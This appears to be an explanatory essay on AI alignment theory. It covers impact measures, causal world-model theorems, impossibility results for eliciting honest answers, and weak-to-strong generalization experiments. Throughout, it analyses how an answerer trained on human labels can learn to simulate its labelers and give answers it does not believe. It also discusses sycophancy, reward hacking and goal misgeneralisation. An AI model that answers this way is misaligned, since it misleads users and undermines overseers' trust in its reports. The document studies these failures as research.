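*Impact measures* deal with side effects more directly by penalising change in the delicate state. In their tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) explain that an agent with an impact measure tries to avoid change, while one with a path-specific objective merely does not try to cause it. An impact measure would penalise the bug report as well, because it changes the engineer's mind. Suppose the engineer reads the answers, and the developers deduct λ points whenever an answer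 leaves the engineer with a different belief than a blank answer would have. Under close scrutiny, the bug report earns 0.8 − 0.8λ and a false "sound" earns 0.5 − 0.5λ, so the bug report scores higher until λ reaches 1. Under light scrutiny, the false answer already scores higher, and the penalty increases its lead.

### Estimating a belief that nobody held

For a single answer, the developers can run an experiment to measure everything needed to compute the objective. They give the engineer the default answer, record the label and compare that label with the answer they want to score. In many longer interactions, even unlimited experiments can't measure everything needed.

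Avin and colleagues proved that a path-specific effect cannot be identified if the action influences some variable along a path that counts toward the effect, and that variable influences the outcome both along a path that counts and along one that does not. Statisticians call this variable a *recanting witness*, because it would have to take one value for one path and another value for the other. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), when the graph has no hidden variables, experiments can identify the effect if and only if there is no recanting witness.

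In the AZT example, pneumonia is a recanting witness. It affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, but only the direct effect counts. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so researchers could answer the corresponding question about painkillers.

The labeling graph has no recanting witness, because the omitted arrow starts at the answer itself, but a conversation can easily have one. Suppose the first answer prompts the engineer to ask a follow-up question. That question affects both the engineer's final belief, which the objective should ignore, and the system's second answer, which it should count. Scoring the conversation would require the follow-up question to be both the one the engineer asked and the one they would have asked after a blank first answer. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single time step.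 Designers can identify them in a simulation by running both versions with the same random events, but the simulated engineer would have to react to answers as a real one does.

Medical statisticians are still working on the same problem. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) notes that separating the paths through a recanting witness requires stronger assumptions about how the data arise. Another option is to exclude all paths through the witness and estimate the remaining effect. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) gives four ways to do this with proxy variables, even when some common causes are unmeasured. In the conversation, excluding those paths would mean giving the first answer no credit for prompting a better question.

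Developers who train a model to predict the missing belief, or the score that would follow from it, may also lack the data to tell whether its predictions are right. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a mobile game whose operator matches a new player against a stronger opponent carrying an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one, but also learns something about how to use it. To remove the manipulation, the operator tells its algorithm to predict what the player would have bought if their opinions of the weapons had not changed. But every player in the data who learned about maces also came to overrate them. An algorithm that attributes the purchases to the knowledge therefore fits the data as well as one that attributes them to the opinion, and the algorithm that credits the knowledge will keep choosing the opponent with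 the mace.

Reading a bug report can likewise change the engineer's opinion of the program, understanding of the code and trust in the answerer. A reward model built to hold only the engineer's opinion of the program fixed might still reward answers for winning trust. Blind labeling avoids this because an engineer who hasn't read the report hasn't changed in any of these ways.

Farquhar and colleagues add that designers must be able to observe the delicate state at least in part, which can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs. A blind label is a coarse observation, since an engineer who answers "sound" might be certain or guessing, but it is enough to score a one-word answer. To give credit for an explanation, the developers would have to find out what the engineer thought of it, which they could do only after the engineer had read the answer.

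## Must a capable answerer learn how its labelers form beliefs?

An answerer's incentives to use or change its labelers' beliefs do not settle how much it has to know about those beliefs. In the program example, an answerer can match every label by saying "sound" whenever the tests pass, without modeling the engineers at all. But the rule works only while most engineers trust the tests. If that changed, the answerer would need a different rule, and to find it without retraining it would have to know something about how engineers judge programs.

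*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to see what works, so to keep making good decisions, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

### The theorem and its conditions

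A *shift* is a change to the environment, modelled as an intervention, and the theorem assumes the agent knows which shift has occurred. Friedl and colleagues, who use the same framework, imagine their weather reporter learning that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A capable reporter stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements. An agent is a rule that returns a policy π_σ for each shift σ. Its *regret* is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible score under that shift.

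Suppose the agent's regret never exceeds δ, so that for every shift σ,

E[U under π_σ] ≥ max_π E[U under π] − δ.

An observer who knows the variables and the scoring rule, and who sees which policy the agent adopts under each shift, can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything upstream of the score, including both the arrows and the probabilities. If δ is zero, the reconstruction is exact. For small δ, the bound on the errors in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the graph may omit weak causal links.

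The theorem has four conditions:

- *Domain dependence.* No single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over the environment.
- *An unmediated decision.* The decision affects the score directly, and affects nothing else that goes on to affect the score.
- *A wide range of shifts.* The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, such as setting all test results to "pass" or reversing every label. It must also cope with random mixtures of these, and with losing some of its inputs.
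- *No fine-tuning.* The theorem holds for "almost all" probabilities. It can fail if, for example, a variable changes only the spread of some quantity and the best decision depends only on the average.

Richens and Everitt do not discuss labelers, but the original labeling graph meets the first two conditions. No fixed policy is best both when all labels are "sound" and when all are "broken", and the engineer's label does not depend on the answer. The theorem covers the labeler's belief because the belief lies upstream of the score. It applies even though the answerer never observes the belief, because a change in an unobserved variable can still change which answer is best.

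### Reading the engineers' habits from a switching point

The proof works by finding the point at which a shift changes the agent's decision, then calculating the probabilities from that point. We can follow the steps in the program example.

Let r be the share of passing programs that ordinary engineers believe to be sound. In the example r is 100%, but suppose the observer doesn't know this. The observer tells the answerer that a share s of the engineers now believe every program is broken, and asks about a program that passes its tests. "Sound" matches the label with probability (1 − s)r, so it is the better answer until this falls to one half. The best answer therefore switches to "broken" at

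s* = 1 − 1/(2r).

| Passing programs that ordinary engineers believe sound (r) | Share of engineers calling everything broken at which the best answer switches (s*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

An answerer that switches at the right point has therefore encoded how ordinary engineers judge passing programs, and the observer can recover r from its behaviour. The observer's estimate is less accurate if the answerer is imperfect. For example, an answerer that switched at 45% instead of the correct 50% would lose at most ten points on passing programs, and the observer would estimate r at 91%.

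The observer then looks for what causes the beliefs. Ordinary engineers never believe "sound" about a program that fails its tests. The observer can learn this too from the answerer's switching point, by replacing some of the beliefs with "sound" instead of "broken". The engineers' beliefs therefore depend on the test results, which gives the arrow H→B. Next, the observer makes every program broken and withholds the test results from the answerer. The best answer is now "broken" until the observer has replaced a third of the beliefs with "sound". At that point half the labels are "sound", made up of the replaced third and a quarter of the remaining two thirds. So the tests must pass a quarter of all broken programs.

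Richens and Everitt ran this kind of reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and measured how its accuracy depended on the agent's regret.

The result improves on the older "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the older theorem states only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. They conclude that the agent's policies are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that the policies suffice to answer any causal question the model could answer. This claim is about the information in the agent's behaviour across shifts, so an enormous table listing the right policy for every shift would also satisfy it.

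### When the labelers never change

A company might train its answerer on labels from one stable group of engineers. The programs could vary widely, and somebody could tamper with the test suite so that every program passed. The engineers would still rely on the tests, so the rule "say 'sound' if the tests pass" would still match every label. If the answerer always sees the test results, that rule is optimal under every shift that doesn't change how the engineers label, so these shifts don't force the answerer to learn anything more.

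The rule does reflect one fact about engineers, that they believe most passing programs are sound. The rule would be the same whether they believed this of 60% of passing programs or all of them. Changes in the group of engineers matter only if they change the best answer. In the program example, the share of engineers who call everything broken could be anywhere from zero to 40% without making any other rule better. An answerer that reported probabilities, under a scoring rule that rewards accurate ones, would have to adjust to much smaller changes.

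Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer kinds of shift to have some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. They also stress that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee that training will produce one, since the training data may not contain enough information. Suppose engineers actually judge programs by how tidy the code is, and tidy programs usually pass their tests. An answerer that sees only test results and labels can learn that the two go together. But it can't learn from any amount of such data that tampering with the tests would leave the labels unchanged, so it wouldn't know what to do after the tampering.

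The theorem also takes the scoring rule as given. Friedl and colleagues note that an agent may instead have internalised a goal that agreed with the training score only on the training data. An answerer that had learned to report facts would not change its answers about programs when the engineers changed. Its regret, measured against the labels, could then be large, so the theorem would not imply that it knows anything about the engineers.

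### When the labeler reads the answer

If the engineer reads the answer before judging it, the answer affects the score through the engineer's belief as well as directly, so the decision is mediated. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, says that requiring an unmediated decision leaves only a very limited set of tasks, since many real applications involve mediation. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to mediated tasks because the requirement of an unmediated decision mainly simplifies the proofs.

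Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025) proves that agents that can adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, even when their actions affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an algorithm for recovering such a model, assuming the agent's policies are optimal. The observer must already know which variables the decision affects directly and what else affects those variables. The algorithm then finds the remaining arrows and the probabilities for every chance node that the decision does not directly affect.

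One of their examples has the same shape as the path from answer to belief to label: a decision affects X, and X affects Y. The observer fixes X at 0, then forces Y to 1 in a growing share of cases. The best decision changes when Y is forced in two cases out of seven, which implies that Y is naturally 0 in 70% of cases when X is 0. With X fixed at 1, the same procedure gives 10%, so X must influence Y. The algorithm does not recover how X depends on the decision.

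The labeler's belief is in the position of X, so the algorithm could show how engineers turn their beliefs into labels. It could not show how the answer and the test results shape those beliefs, which matters most here.

A calculation with the program example suggests why this part is harder to recover. Under light scrutiny, the engineer approves a false "sound" about a broken program 90% of the time and an honest bug report 80% of the time. If the observer replaces a share s of beliefs with "broken", the false answer scores 0.9(1 − s) and the bug report scores 0.8(1 − s) + s. The bug report becomes the better answer once s passes 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold would be the same if the approval rates were 50% and 40%. Replacing beliefs with "sound", or reversing them, doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the choice of answer always depends only on the difference between the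 approval rates.

A robust answerer must therefore know how much more often one answer convinces the engineer than the other does, but need not know how often either does. In the original graph, knowing the difference between the two answers' chances of matching the label also gave both chances, because the answer didn't affect the label and the chances had to add up to one. The difference in how often the answers convince the engineer is also all the answerer needs to pick the more persuasive one.

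### Dependence on the way beliefs form

In the original labeling graph, changing one engineer's belief about one program cannot change the answer, but the answerer's policy can still depend heavily on how engineers form beliefs in general. Graphs in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) show both facts.

A *mechanised causal graph* gives each variable V a second node, Ṽ, for the mechanism that determines how V depends on its parents. Persuading an engineer that a particular program is broken changes the belief B, while replacing the engineers with people who distrust test suites changes B̃, the way beliefs form. The mechanism of the decision, D̃, is the answerer's policy. An arrow from B̃ to D̃ means that a change in B̃ can change the policy, provided the answerer can learn of the change before the policy is settled.

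In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of an icy strip of three squares and chooses left or right, with the cheese probably on the right. The mouse should choose right if it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, but left if the ice changed so that it slipped more than half the time. Its policy therefore depends on the mechanism that turns its choices into positions.

The graph has one of these arrows, from Ṽ to D̃, if an extra parent V̂ attached to the variable V can still provide information about the score once the agent's observations and decision are known. In the labeling graph, the path B̂→B→L→U remains open, so the policy can depend on how beliefs form. The corresponding paths for the fact and the test results are blocked because they run through H, which the answerer already knows.

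| Variable | Can its value have a response incentive? | Can the best policy depend on its mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Y, the queried fact | yes, through the test results | no |
| X, the private evidence | no | no |
| H, the shared evidence | yes | no |
| B, the labeler's belief | no | yes |
| L, the label | no | yes |

The two columns have opposite entries for everything except the private evidence. In individual cases, the answer changes with the fact and the test results, but the rule for choosing answers depends on the engineers.

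This dependence need not lie inside the answerer. Kenton and colleagues compare a trained policy to a thermostat. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, an installed thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the training process as the agent, and generally not the frozen policy it produces. If the company hired sceptical engineers and retrained its answerer, the new version might say "broken" where the old one said "sound", though each version only followed a fixed rule. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that changes its behaviour without retraining, so they can draw a conclusion about what the agent itself has learned.

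Mechanised graphs can also show influence that an ordinary graph does not show. Everitt and colleagues had concluded that a recommender scored on the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the model was built. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. In their view, such a recommender influences people in a goal-directed way, even though the ordinary graph shows no control incentive.

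A similar case is a frozen reward model that learned from engineers who had read the answers. The engineers' susceptibility to persuasion shaped the reward model, which in turn shapes the policy (B̃→Ũ→D̃). Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism except the agent's own policy depends on other mechanisms.

### Having a model and using it

An answerer that has learned how engineers form beliefs need not answer as they would. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse of their main theorem. A causal model of the environment is enough to find good policies for any scoring rule that depends on the model's variables, and a more accurate model gives lower regret. A model that can predict the label from the test results can therefore also estimate the fact from the trace, and the answerer's objective determines which estimate it reports.

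A fully robust labeler simulator would know enough to answer honestly, even when it gave false answers about broken programs that pass their tests. To handle missing test results, it would have to know how the trace reflects the program's state and how that state affects the tests.

An answerer trained and scored on the facts alone would not have to learn about the engineers, since their beliefs would not affect its score. It might learn about them anyway, because a system trained on a lot of human writing will probably pick up much about how engineers think.

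One way to test whether an answerer uses a model of its labelers is to tell it that the labelers have changed, for example that 60% of engineers now call everything broken, and then ask about the same programs again.

| Answerer | Sound program that passes | Broken program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| fixed rule: "sound" if the tests pass | sound | sound |
| labeler simulator that adapts to the change | broken | broken |
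| honest answerer with the trace | sound | broken |

Before the news, the adaptable simulator would have said "sound" about both programs. Its switch to "broken" shows that it uses information about the engineers, although the new answer happens to be true of the second program. The honest answerer doesn't change its answers, whether or not it could have predicted what the engineers would say. But the fixed rule doesn't change its answers either, so an answerer can pass this test and still repeat the engineers' mistakes.

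Honesty can even require a model of the labelers. In Friedl and colleagues' framework, a question can be about any variable in the environment, including the labeler's belief. If someone asks whether an engineer would judge a program sound, an honest answerer has to work out what the engineer would conclude from the tests and report that, even when the trace shows the program is broken.

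## Does correct feedback in training make the answerer honest?

In the program example, honesty lowers the answerer's score by ten points because the engineer mislabels one program in ten. The developers could respond by training only on programs the engineer can judge. Suppose they drop every broken program that passes its tests. Of every 90 programs left, 60 are sound and pass, 30 are broken and fail, and all the labels are correct.

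An honest answerer and a labeler simulator both match every label in this filtered set. The company then uses the answerer on newer code, where half of the programs are broken in ways the tests miss.

| Setting | Honest answerer | Labeler simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training: labels matched | 100% | 100% |
| Deployment, half the programs subtly broken: facts matched | 100% | 50% |

The filtered set contains no programs that pass but have a faulty trace. An answerer could therefore call such programs sound, call them broken or answer at random, and still get a perfect training score.

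Friedl and colleagues prove general theorems about this situation and about training in which some labels are false. Their paper's title refers to impossibility, a stronger word than the theorems support.

### What the developers control

A *training strategy*, in this framework, consists of an objective, a sampling procedure and an algorithm. The objective is a scoring rule that depends only on variables the developers can observe. The sampling procedure builds a dataset by choosing among the available training conditions and recording the developers' observations and the resulting scores. The algorithm uses the dataset to turn an initial system into a trained one.

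Let S be the set of probability distributions available in training. An answerer is *robustly capable on S* if its policy is optimal for every distribution in S. The filtered example has only one distribution, the two-to-one mix of easy programs, and both answerers are robustly capable on it. To solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, a strategy must produce an answerer that is robustly capable and honest, even about facts the developers cannot observe.

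Economists know how to get people to reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But Friedl and colleagues point out that this only works if the auctioneer hands over the object. A deployed answerer gets no reward for an honest answer, so training has to produce honesty that continues without one.

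### When honest answers are the true ones

Honest and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable answerer whose inputs always reveal the truth (Theorem 4.1). Formally, Y must be *guessable*, meaning that for every combination of inputs that can occur, one value of Y is the most probable and that value is almost certainly correct. Friedl and colleagues show that this is the same as requiring the true value to have probability 1 given the inputs, so the condition fails if a trace misleads even once in a million programs.

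The proof starts from the world-model theorem of Richens and Everitt and carries its error bound through to the answer:

1. If the answerer's regret stays below δ under every shift, its causal model gets each conditional probability right to within a constant multiple of δ.
2. The probability of any value of Y is a sum of products of such conditional probabilities, with one factor for Y and one for each variable upstream of it. Replacing the answerer's factors with the true ones, one at a time, changes the total by at most a multiple of δ each time. The total error is therefore also at most a multiple of δ.
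3. The same bound holds for the joint probability of Y and the inputs, and for the probability of the inputs alone. Dividing one by the other gives the probability of Y given the inputs, again with an error proportional to δ.
4. The true value y* has probability 1 given the inputs, so for some constant K,

P_A(Y = y* | Q, X, H) ≥ 1 − Kδ.

Once Kδ is below one half, the true value must be the answerer's best guess.

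The division in step 3 makes K large if some combination of inputs is rare, because a small error in a tiny probability can be a large relative error. The regret the proof allows shrinks roughly in proportion to the probability of the rarest combination. If broken programs that pass are very rare, the theorem guarantees true answers about them only for an answerer extremely close to optimal.

### When some labels are predictably false

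Theorem 5.1 covers the unfiltered training set. A labeler makes *learnable mistakes* if, for some distribution in S and some combination of inputs, the most probable label differs from the most probable fact:

argmax_y P(L = y | Q, X, H) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | Q, X, H).

In the original example, this happens whenever the tests pass but the trace shows a fault. The label is then certain to be "sound" even though the program is certainly broken.

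According to the theorem, if the labeler makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable answerer is dishonest and simulates the evaluation. In the proof, an answer scores 1 if it matches the label, so the optimal answer is the most probable label. For some inputs, this label differs from the most probable fact. A capable answerer believes the most probable fact, so on those inputs it gives an answer it does not believe.

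Friedl and colleagues cite the full version of Theorem 4.1 for the claim about what the answerer believes. That version requires Y to be guessable, but the statement of Theorem 5.1 omits this condition. The program example meets the condition because the trace always shows the truth, but many realistic cases would not.

The conclusion holds without guessability, though the proof should then rely on the world-model theorem directly. An answerer that is optimal under every shift has an accurate causal model, so its best guess is the objectively most probable value, even when that value is uncertain. Suppose the trace is wrong for 5% of programs. Of every 100 programs, 12.5 pass their tests but have a trace that shows a fault, and 9.5 of those are broken while 3 are sound. An answerer that sees this combination should be 76% sure that the program is broken. The engineer will still label the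 program "sound", so the optimal answerer says "sound" against its own best guess.

More seriously, the theorem is stated for answerers that are robustly capable on a training distribution, but the results about beliefs used in its proof require low regret under every shift. For example, an answerer that never learned to read traces and relies on the tests matches every label in the unfiltered set. It is therefore optimal in training, but it also believes what it says. So the theorem holds for answerers that have low regret under every shift, while one that is only optimal in training may be sincerely wrong, and both tell the user that a broken program is sound.

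### Random errors do much less harm

Friedl and colleagues distinguish systematic mistakes from noisy ones that nobody can predict, and note that noisy mistakes may leave the incentive for honesty intact. Two training sets with equally accurate labels illustrate the difference. In both, 65% of programs are sound and pass their tests, 30% are broken and fail, and 5% are broken but pass. One group of engineers knows the truth about every program but clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. The other group never misclicks but judges every program by its tests.

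| Labels, 95% of them true | Labels matched by an honest answerer | Labels matched by going by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| random misclicks | 95% | 90.5% |
| engineers fooled by the tests | 95% | 100% |

No policy can score above 95% on the first set, because nothing in the inputs helps predict a misclick. Answering honestly still scores highest at any rate of random error below one half, although its lead shrinks as the rate rises. The developers would learn little from the overall accuracy of their labels, because it is the same in both sets.

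An error can be systematic without being a learnable mistake in the formal sense. If the engineers caught 60% of the subtle faults, they would err only on broken programs that pass, and the answerer could tell from the trace where to expect those errors. "Broken" would still be the most probable label for those programs, so an answerer that must choose one word would do best by being honest. But an answerer that reports probabilities would do best by giving "broken" a probability of only 60%, even when it knows the program is broken.

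Experiments with self-generated errors give evidence of the difference. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained models on problems with up to 18 digits, partly on the models' own answers, and then on 19-digit problems with random errors in the labels. Performance held up even with 80% of those labels corrupted. The true answer can remain the most common label when random errors are spread over a huge number of possible values, which would be impossible for a yes-or-no question with 80% of its labels wrong. Self-generated labels did more harm than randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy, as one would expect if the models learned the mistakes as a pattern.

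*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) found the opposite. Its method has a pretrained model produce labels for a task, which then serve as examples in the prompt. These labels worked substantially better than correct labels with random errors added to match their accuracy. The suggested explanation is that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. The theorem concerns only which policy is optimal, and random errors may leave honesty optimal while still making it harder for a model to recognise what the labels are about, especially from few examples.

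### When every label is true

Filtering out the false labels removes the penalty for honesty, but an honest answerer still ties with the simulator. Friedl and colleagues use three more definitions to describe such ties. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two scoring rules if both rules have the same optimal policies for every distribution in S. The rules *substantially diverge* if, under some shift, every policy that is optimal for one scores very badly on the other. An answerer *goal misgeneralises* if it is robustly capable on S by the training score, but on new distributions it is robustly capable by a different score and scores very badly on the original.

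Lemma 1 applies to any training, whether or not it involves questions. If a strategy may output any system that is robustly capable on S, and S is ambiguous between the training score and a substantially divergent one, then the strategy may output a system that goal misgeneralises. To prove this, consider a system that is optimal for the divergent score under every shift. The two scores have the same optimal policies on S, so the system is also optimal for the training score there, and the strategy may output it. But under some shift outside S, the system does very badly on the training score.

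Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to question answering. One scoring rule gives 1 for the most probable value of the fact, given the answerer's inputs, and the other gives 1 for matching the label. If the labeler makes no mistakes on S, the most probable fact and the most probable label are the same for all inputs, so both rules have the same optimal policies. But if the labeler makes mistakes under some shift outside S, the two rules have different optimal answers there. By the lemma, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable answerers may then produce a simulator.

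The filtered program example meets these conditions. The training labels contain no mistakes, but the simulator is right only half the time after a shift towards subtly broken programs.

The theorem's standard for a faultless labeler is slightly weaker than always being right. Without a trace, the answerer would see only the test results, just as the engineer does. The engineer would wrongly label one in seven passing programs "sound", but these labels would not count as mistakes, because "sound" is also the best guess from the answerer's inputs.

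In the proof, a single disagreement between the scoring rules is also enough for substantial divergence. If the tests fooled the engineer about one deployed program in a million, the simulator would hardly do worse than an honest answerer. Since the definition allows any shift, one can usually choose another that makes such programs common, as they are in the deployment example. But the theorem does not establish how likely deployment is to involve such a shift.

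If the filter is almost perfect, the simulator can still outscore the honest answerer. If one program in a thousand in the training set is broken but passes its tests and is labeled "sound", the simulator scores a tenth of a point higher, and Theorem 5.1 applies instead of 5.2. In practice, that difference may be too small to affect the result of training.

### What "impossibility" means here

A strategy is *indifferent* between two answerers if, as far as the developers know, its algorithm may output either. Theorem 5.2 assumes that the strategy is indifferent between all answerers that are robustly capable on S. The proof shows that a simulator is one of these answerers, so the strategy may output a simulator. By the same reasoning, it may also output an honest answerer.

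So the theorem rules out certainty for this kind of strategy, but it doesn't give the probability that training produces a simulator. It would hold for a strategy that produced a simulator in half of all training runs, and also for one that did so in only one run in a billion, provided the developers couldn't exclude that outcome.

The paper's abstract concludes more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. The proof does not cover all such strategies, because it assumes that training is indifferent between honest answerers and equally accurate simulators. The theorem would not apply to training that was based only on answers but was known to favour honest answerers. Developers could also try to select for honesty by examining how the system computes its answers.

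There are reasons to expect real training to favour some rules over others. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions earlier. If reporting the facts is the simplest rule that roughly fits the labels, a network might learn that rule even though it doesn't fit a few labeling errors. But simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. Harris and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a simple habit that fits a lot of the feedback. The theorems cannot determine which rule training will favour for a particular answerer, so that question requires experimental evidence.

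### Strong models with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) studied the labeling problem using a small model in place of people who know less than the machine they are training. The small model learns a task from true labels and then labels new examples. A larger pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels, including the errors. The tasks were 22 language-processing datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer.

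To measure success, they used the *performance gap recovered*, which EleutherAI writes as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

"Weak" is the small model's performance, and "ceiling" is the large model's performance when trained on true labels. In the original program example, the engineer judges 90% of programs correctly and the ceiling is 100%. An honest answerer would have a PGR of 1, and one that perfectly simulated the labeler would have a PGR of 0.

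The students usually did better than their teachers. Theorem 5.1 is about optimal policies, and the students were not optimal, so this result doesn't contradict it, even though the teachers' mistakes were often predictable. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting the labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero, but their students trained briefly on limited data. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires true labels.

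One can detect copied errors by comparing how often the student agrees with the teacher to how often the teacher is right. A student that never repeated a mistake could not agree with its teacher more often than the teacher was right. On all the tasks and at all model sizes, ordinary training produced high agreement, often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy, so the students were copying some of the errors.

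Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging because one might have expected them to learn those errors better. But Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this. Small models' errors seem hard for large models to imitate, and nobody had trained the large models to predict small ones. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. If so, human errors will be easier to copy than the errors in these experiments, and the results are too optimistic for the case that matters, which is training on human labels.

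### Letting the student disagree

A change to the training objective reduced the copying. It rewards the student partly for agreeing with its own confident predictions:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, weak label) + α · CE(f, f̂).

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The student's prediction is f, and f̂ is that prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight α rises during the early part of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

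The extra term strengthens whichever answers the student already tends to give. It would make an answerer that starts out relying on the trace more likely to contradict the engineer, but it would make one that starts out predicting the engineer a more confident simulator. The method therefore depends on how the pretrained model tends to answer at first, and Burns and colleagues have the same worry about models that predict people well.

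Even training on weak labels can make the truth easier to read from a model's activations, though the model may still repeat the labels' errors in its answers. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on models' final activations. It averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models first trained on weak labels. Fully training the models on true labels gave 82%.

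### What accuracy hides

Later papers have tried to explain why the students don't simply imitate their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups: the student can represent more than the teacher, training restrains the student more strongly, or training stops before the student has learned all the teacher's errors. The last two give little reassurance about a highly capable answerer under long training, since they depend on keeping the student from fitting its labels too well.

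*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can train on a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It proposes that the two models have different knowledge. The student's final accuracy doesn't show how many of the teacher's errors it copied. Out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the teacher gets 30 wrong and the trained student gets 25 wrong. The student must have corrected at least 5 of the teacher's errors, but it could have copied the other 25, or corrected all 30 and made 25 errors of its own.

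Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* that one has to look beyond overall accuracy to find failures in the teacher's blind spots, where a strong model can become confidently wrong. In the program example, the blind spot is the broken programs that pass, which the simulator's overall accuracy of 90% would hide.

*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to keep bad labels out of training. It trains a network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label is correct, then uses the predictions to filter the labels. This automates the filter in the program example. The title describes the resulting generalisation as near-lossless. But if the teacher's activations contain no sign of the errors that fool it completely, the filter will keep those errors. Similarly, an engineer who sees only passing tests has no reason to be less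 sure of the broken programs than of the working ones.

Harris and colleagues built a predictable error into the reward. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, with s drawn between 0.5 and 1.5 for each problem. After training, the model wrongly agreed with the user 47.9% of the time, almost the same as the 47.4% before training. This is weak evidence that training teaches errors, because if all values of s were equally likely, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earned the same reward on average, and the model had no incentive to change its existing habit.

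In another version, each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a level that never occurred in training. Wrongful agreement fell to 21.6% on average, but only six of the nine models learned to follow the description, while the other three kept agreeing. The successful models resemble the labeler simulator that adapts when its labelers change, except that here the developers asked for a labeler whom nobody could sway. The task was one-digit addition, which is easy, and a model would need to know much more to work out what an ideal engineer would say about an unreadable trace.

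### From easy questions to hard ones

The experiments closest to Theorem 5.2 train models on correctly labeled easy questions and test them on hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or above. The models did about as well on the hard puzzles as they had without the training, or slightly worse, although they improved on average across all puzzles. But on a selection of language tasks, training on only the easiest 30% or 50% of examples, as rated by GPT-4, worked very well.

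Later results are also mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided several benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and trained models on one level at a time. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, models trained on the easiest level did well on similar questions, but their performance fell quickly from the middle levels upwards. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 simpler instances of its tasks. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on harder instances, and reinforcement learning generalised best.

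Most of these experiments measure whether a skill carries over, not whether the model is honest. A model that fails at hard chess puzzles probably can't solve them, however honest it is. An experiment can distinguish an honest answerer from a simulator only if its hard questions are ones that the model can answer correctly and the labeler would get wrong.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, come closer to this. They argue that the usual test datasets are too easy, partly because they contain no feature that stands out to the model more than truth does. A labeler's likely opinion could be such a feature. They built datasets with a more prominent competing feature, datasets with unbalanced training examples, and datasets with questions to which the model could give no well-defined answer. They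 tested methods that train on easy questions and methods that use no labels. None performed reliably well on any of the challenges, and combining methods only partly helped.

True labels can also fail on questions like those in training. Azarbal summarises an experiment from the post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, in which training on perfectly labeled outcomes increased a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its tests, even when training and test questions came from the same distribution. The researchers used context distillation, generating answers under one prompt and training the model on them under another. Half of the reasoning in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The model could learn from this reasoning to think about what would pass, even if every final answer was correct.

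## Can better-informed or more varied labelers break the dependence?

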